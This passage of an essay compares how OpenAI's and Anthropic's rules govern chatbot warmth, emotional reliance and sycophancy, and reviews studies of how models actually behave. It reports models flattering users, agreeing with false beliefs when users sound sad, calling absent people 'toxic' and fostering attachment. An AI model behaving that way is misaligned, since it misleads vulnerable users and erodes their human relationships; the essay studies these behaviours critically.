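| Be warm | Guideline | The user or the app's developer, even by implication |

The ranking makes tone the easiest thing to change, which seems right because the model should use different tones with a grieving user and one who has just got into law school. Under the rule about other people, the model may not take part in a relationship that undermines the user's "capacity or desire for meaningful human interactions", even in a companion app that another company builds on OpenAI's models.

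These rules are weakest against flattery. An app's developer could instruct the model to take the user's side in every quarrel, and that instruction would override the rule against sycophancy. It's unclear whether the rule about real-world ties would still prevent this, because one flattering reply would hardly damage Mara's capacity for friendship, though fifty might.

The rule about equal standards may not help either. OpenAI's example is a mathematical proof, which should get the same grade whether the student is named Mike or Maria. Mara and her sister would give the chatbot different accounts in separate conversations, so it couldn't compare them. It could still tell each sister that it had heard only one side.

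Anthropic relies less on fixed rules. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that rules are more predictable and make violations easier to spot, but they generally prefer to train good judgment, which can handle cases nobody foresaw. They also worry that a model could learn the wrong thing from a rigid rule. If Claude had to recommend professional help in every emotional conversation, even when this wasn't in the person's interest, it might learn that it cares more about "covering myself" than about the person's needs.

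This approach suits a student who calls her therapist in March and again in June, because the right answer depends on what she can do for herself at the time. But outsiders will find it harder to tell whether a surprising reply was good judgment or a mistake.

Anthropic wants Claude's values and personality to stay the same while its tone adapts, much as an actor keeps their own values while playing a part. It also wants Claude to hold on to those values when a user applies persistent pressure or claims that Claude's "true self" is different. The document setting out these aims covers Anthropic's general models, and the company says some specialized ones don't fully fit it.

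### Honesty and reliance

Both companies rule out white lies, though OpenAI's rule is a default that users can switch off. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user has cheated on his girlfriend and asks whether she will ever forgive him. Telling him that she surely will if he's sorry counts as a violation, because the model would be lying to reduce his anxiety. In the compliant reply, the model sympathizes, explains that nobody can predict her response, and offers to talk about rebuilding trust.

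OpenAI also wants the model to be a "firm sounding board" that doesn't change its position just because the user holds a different one. Someone who swings between idealizing and devaluing a friend would therefore get roughly the same assessment of the friend each time, unless the friend had done something in between.

Neither company forbids emotional support. When a user says they feel a little lonely tonight, OpenAI's model should offer to talk, without saying that the user is special to it or that it wishes it could hold them. It doesn't have to suggest talking to a friend immediately. But if a user wants to stop talking to all their friends, the model should gently question the plan and suggest telling those friends how it feels to be misunderstood.

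Anthropic asks Claude to consider a person's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate wishes, "without being paternalistic or dishonest". Claude can support someone who relies on it emotionally while showing that it cares that they have other support. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection.

That test is harder to apply to people whose feelings change quickly. At three in the morning, Mara may want only to hear that she was right, but on a calm afternoon she might say she would rather make up with her sister. To find out which kind of help she endorses, a chatbot should therefore ask her when she is calm.

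OpenAI does little to limit availability. It describes the assistant as "ever-patient, always-available" and asks it to consider the trust this creates. But it also tells the model not to try to end a chat before the user signals that they're done, and never to quit a conversation about mental health. These rules protect people in distress from being cut off, but they also leave anxious users entirely responsible for deciding when they've had enough reassurance.

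OpenAI says it isn't trying to keep people talking for its own sake. Its *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, distinguishes benefit to users from time spent on the site. That month OpenAI also updated a model to use fewer teasers, such as "You'll never believe…", at the end of replies.

For teenagers, OpenAI puts more emphasis on help from parents and other trusted adults. Its *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* quotes the American Psychological Association's advice that young people might benefit from AI tools if they balance those tools with human contact.

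### Do the models follow the rules?

In the reservoirsamples blog post *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, OpenAI's head of model behavior promised more tests of how models affect people emotionally. The company published results in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* in October 2025. On more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about emotional reliance, an automated grader rated 97% of the updated GPT-5's replies compliant, compared with 50% for the previous version. Clinicians found 42% fewer undesirable replies from the updated model than from GPT-4o.

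These are large improvements, but OpenAI wrote the standard, chose the conversations and built the grader. The clinicians also agreed only 71–77% of the time, so a score of 97% is more precise than expert opinion on what a good reply is. OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for later models, which should at least make a problem like the one in April 2025 harder to miss.

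An academic benchmark found less favorable results for somewhat older models. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2026) tested four models with 368 prompts. In all four, replies that reinforced companionship, for instance by flattering users or presenting AI as better than people, were much more common than replies that maintained boundaries, for instance by recommending human support.

The categories are debatable because a humanlike, friendly reply counts as reinforcing companionship even if it does no harm. A test of separate prompts also can't show what happens when someone has the same conversation every night for a month.

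The best published evidence on Claude in ordinary use comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic researchers and outside colleagues. The researchers used automated tools to analyze 1.5 million conversations without reading them individually, looking for ones that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's values with the AI's judgment, or lead the user to act against their own values.

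Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorting beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. But the risks were concentrated in personal areas such as relationships. In some conversations, Claude called people it knew only from the user's account "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told the user what to do about the relationship. Such responses are unhelpful to someone prone to devaluing people.

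In other cases, Claude wrote complete romantic messages for users who came back 50 or 100 times for the next one. It included emojis and advice, such as waiting three or four hours before sending. Some users later regretted sending messages the AI had written, with comments such as "it wasn't me".

Conversations with a moderate or severe risk also got a thumbs-up more often than usual. Their share of the feedback data appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, though Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell whether the models, the users or the people who leave feedback had changed. They measured the potential for harm rather than actual harm, because a transcript seldom shows what the user did next.

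### How common is dependence?

OpenAI estimated in an October 2025 report that about 0.15% of users in a given week, and 0.03% of messages, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Sharma and colleagues cite 800 million weekly users around that time. If both numbers are right, about 1.2 million people a week showed such signs.

In the Claude data, about one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, more than three times the rate for severe risk of distorted beliefs. Vulnerability is different from dependence, since someone in the middle of a divorce can be very vulnerable and use Claude only once.

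The earlier study of donated Character.AI and Replika chats found signs of emotional overreliance in 63% of conversations. That is far higher than OpenAI's estimate, but people choose those apps for company, and the study counted any conversation with at least one sign. OpenAI's estimate covers all ChatGPT users, including those who use it for practical tasks such as fixing a spreadsheet. Automated detection also relies on what people type, so it may miss someone who has stopped calling friends but never mentions it.

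Dependence is probably rare among general chatbot users overall and common among people who use AI for companionship. None of these figures is specific to people with insecure attachment or borderline personality disorder, and an average over 800 million users is very weak evidence about them.

### Turning the warmth up and down

In writing these rules, developers assume they can make a model warm without making it clingy or dishonest. Two sets of experiments tested the effects of changing the models themselves.

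Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied how strongly a model sought a relationship with the user. They found the pattern of network activity associated with this behavior, then added more or less of it as the model wrote its replies, which let them randomly assign people to different levels of relationship-seeking. Their trials had 3,532 participants, some of whom used the model for four weeks.

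People liked the relationship-seeking versions at first, but the appeal faded over the month. Their attachment still grew, as did their intention to seek AI companionship in future. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the way "wanting" something can separate from "liking" it when a habit forms. A month of use had no detectable benefit for people's psychological or social health.

Moderately relationship-seeking models, rather than the most strongly relationship-seeking ones, were the most appealing and produced the most attachment. A company that adjusted its model to maximize users' enjoyment could therefore unintentionally end up close to the setting that produces the most attachment.

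This is stronger evidence than a survey of companion users, but the trials lasted only a month and varied how much the model sought closeness, not how predictable it was.

*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) compared five models with versions trained to give warmer replies, using factual questions, medical questions and conspiracy theories. The warmer versions had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher and were more likely to agree with a user's false belief, especially when the user sounded sad.

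Any further training can damage a model, so the researchers also trained models to be colder. The colder models didn't show the same loss of accuracy, which suggests that the warmth was responsible. The warm models still did well on standard benchmarks, so a developer who ran only those could miss the problem.

Cheng et al. suggested that developers could change a chatbot's judgments without making its manner less kind. Ibrahim and colleagues show that training one may also change the other. The five models they studied are old now, and a developer could train for warmth and accuracy together. But the developer would have to check that a sad user gets the same facts as a cheerful one.

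Denton, Davani and colleagues at Google argue in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) that a common cause is training that rewards what people prefer in the moment, as the training for OpenAI's April 2025 update did. They want training to reflect long-term effects too, but nobody yet has a reward signal that can predict from one reply whether a friendship will fade over the next year.

### The same quarrel every night

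Suppose Mara sent her sister a message telling her never to call again, and her sister hasn't been in touch since. Every night, Mara asks a chatbot whether she was wrong. On the first night, it acknowledges her hurt and tells her the message was too harsh. The table shows how its later replies might change.

| Night | What Mara brings | What changes in the reply |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The same question | It answers again, more briefly, and asks what she hopes will happen with her sister |
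| 5 | The same question, in nearly the same words | It mentions that she has asked this every night, and asks what she wants from hearing the answer again |
| 6 | A new fact: her sister has cancelled four times this year | It agrees that this is a fair complaint, but still considers the message too harsh |
| 8 | A wish to apologize | It asks her to write the first draft and then comments on it |
| 10 | She sent the apology and has had no reply | It comforts her at more length, because this is a new hurt |

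The chatbot's kindness, honesty and standards should stay the same. Its verdict can change on the sixth night because the facts have changed, but it shouldn't depend on whether Mara is furious or in tears. If she mentions wanting to hurt herself, the chatbot should drop the plan and deal with that first.

It changes how much reassurance it gives and how much of the work it does. By the fifth night, repeating the full answer would probably calm Mara only until the next day.

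The chatbot needs a memory of earlier conversations to do any of this. Without one, it would treat every night as the first and give Mara a reasonable answer ten times. It also needs her consent, because if it suddenly started asking why she was back, it could seem to have lost patience. On the second night, it could ask whether she wants it to point out when she is repeating herself.

### Four proposals and their problems

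The replies to Mara combine several ideas researchers have suggested for keeping an AI dependable without letting it do everything. Most of these ideas have been only partly tested.

One option is to keep the standards fixed but vary the difficulty. Mara could rehearse her apology with a chatbot playing her sister, who forgives her at once one evening and is still angry the next, while the feedback applies the same standards to every attempt. Researchers have tested parts of this with virtual job interviewers and feedback for trainee counselors. No trial appears to have tested whether such rehearsals make anyone's relationships more stable.

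The main danger is that an unpredictable chatbot may feel familiar to someone who grew up with an unpredictable parent. Occasional, unpredictable kindness can also keep people coming back. A chatbot should therefore play a difficult character only in a rehearsal that the user has chosen and can stop, and should otherwise stay predictable.

A second proposal is to reduce support as the user's skill grows. Denton and colleagues cite early evidence from education that generative AI can support learning over time if its help is carefully structured, but that unstructured help can make learning worse. This approach seems to be untested for emotional support. A chatbot would have to work out from text alone whether Mara needs less help. If her messages become short and calm, she may be coping, or she may have given up on her sister.

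Fading could also discourage progress, because a person who fears abandonment would have a good reason not to do well if the chatbot became more distant whenever she did. To avoid this, the chatbot could offer less reassurance and do less drafting while remaining just as friendly and easy to reach. It could also ask how things went with her sister, so that good news gets as much attention as a crisis.

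OpenAI's rules already include the third proposal, prompting people to turn to others, but the evidence that it works is weak. The survey that linked such prompts to contacting friends can't show whether the prompts caused the contact, and in the month-long ChatGPT trial, more frequent reminders weren't associated with more time spent with others. A trial could test this by turning the prompts on for a random half of users and comparing how often each half calls and visits other people.

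A prompt to call a friend is paternalistic, and rather cruel, if the person has no friends. For example, a housebound widower of 78 might use a chatbot that ends every evening by suggesting that he reach out to someone. He knows he is lonely and has decided that talking to a machine is better than silence. The survey of older people in Guangzhou suggests he may be right, though it can't prove it. It would be more respectful to ask him once whether he wants more company. If he does, the chatbot could help him find something specific, such as a phone group for widowers, and if he doesn't, it should drop the subject.

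Prompts to seek help can also feel like rejection. The medical journal publisher JMIR illustrates this on its blog with a transcript in which an AI companion called Stevie turns impersonal after an update. When its user, Sofia, begs it to be itself again, it replies that it can't form relationships and suggests that she contact someone she trusts or a mental health professional. Each part of the reply is sensible, but a frightened person can take the whole as being told to go away.

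OpenAI's rules partly anticipate this. When a user admits to suicidal thoughts, a reply breaks the rules if it opens with "I am not a therapist" and a recommendation to find one. A compliant reply first acknowledges the pain, then mentions friends, family and a crisis line. Anthropic also objects to automatic referrals. Timing and wording probably matter most to people who expect rejection. A chatbot can make clear that it is suggesting an additional person to talk to and isn't ending the conversation, but it is not known whether anxiously attached people would hear it that way.

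The last proposal is that developers give users notice before updates. OpenAI's practice varies. It announced the final retirement of GPT-4o, a model people had mourned in public, from ChatGPT 15 days ahead, but gave users of GPT-4.5 30 days and users of o3, a model for complex reasoning, 90 days. It also changed the tone or style of its Instant models five times between January 22 and May 28, 2026, and announced each of those changes on the day it made them.

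The experiment in which a warning softened the end of an immersive AI interaction suggests that notice helps, but it covered only a single session. Nobody seems to have compared two weeks' notice with three months' for a companion someone has had for years. Longer notice might give people time to say goodbye, or it might prolong the dread of those who fear abandonment.

Safety is the strongest reason against a fixed notice period. OpenAI was right to withdraw its April 2025 update within days. A company that had promised 90 days' notice would have had to leave a harmful model running or break its promise. A reasonable compromise might be to promise notice for retirements and planned personality changes, and an immediate explanation for urgent fixes.

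A developer that gives users notice must also decide what kind of ending to give them. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* recalls the Tamagotchi, a virtual pet of the 1990s that died if its owner neglected it, which upset many children. But some well-cared-for Tamagotchis grew up, found a partner and moved out. The paper suggests that a happy story like this might make it easier to part with an AI companion. A grieving adult could just as easily find it insulting, particularly one who knows that the company withdrew the companion to save money.
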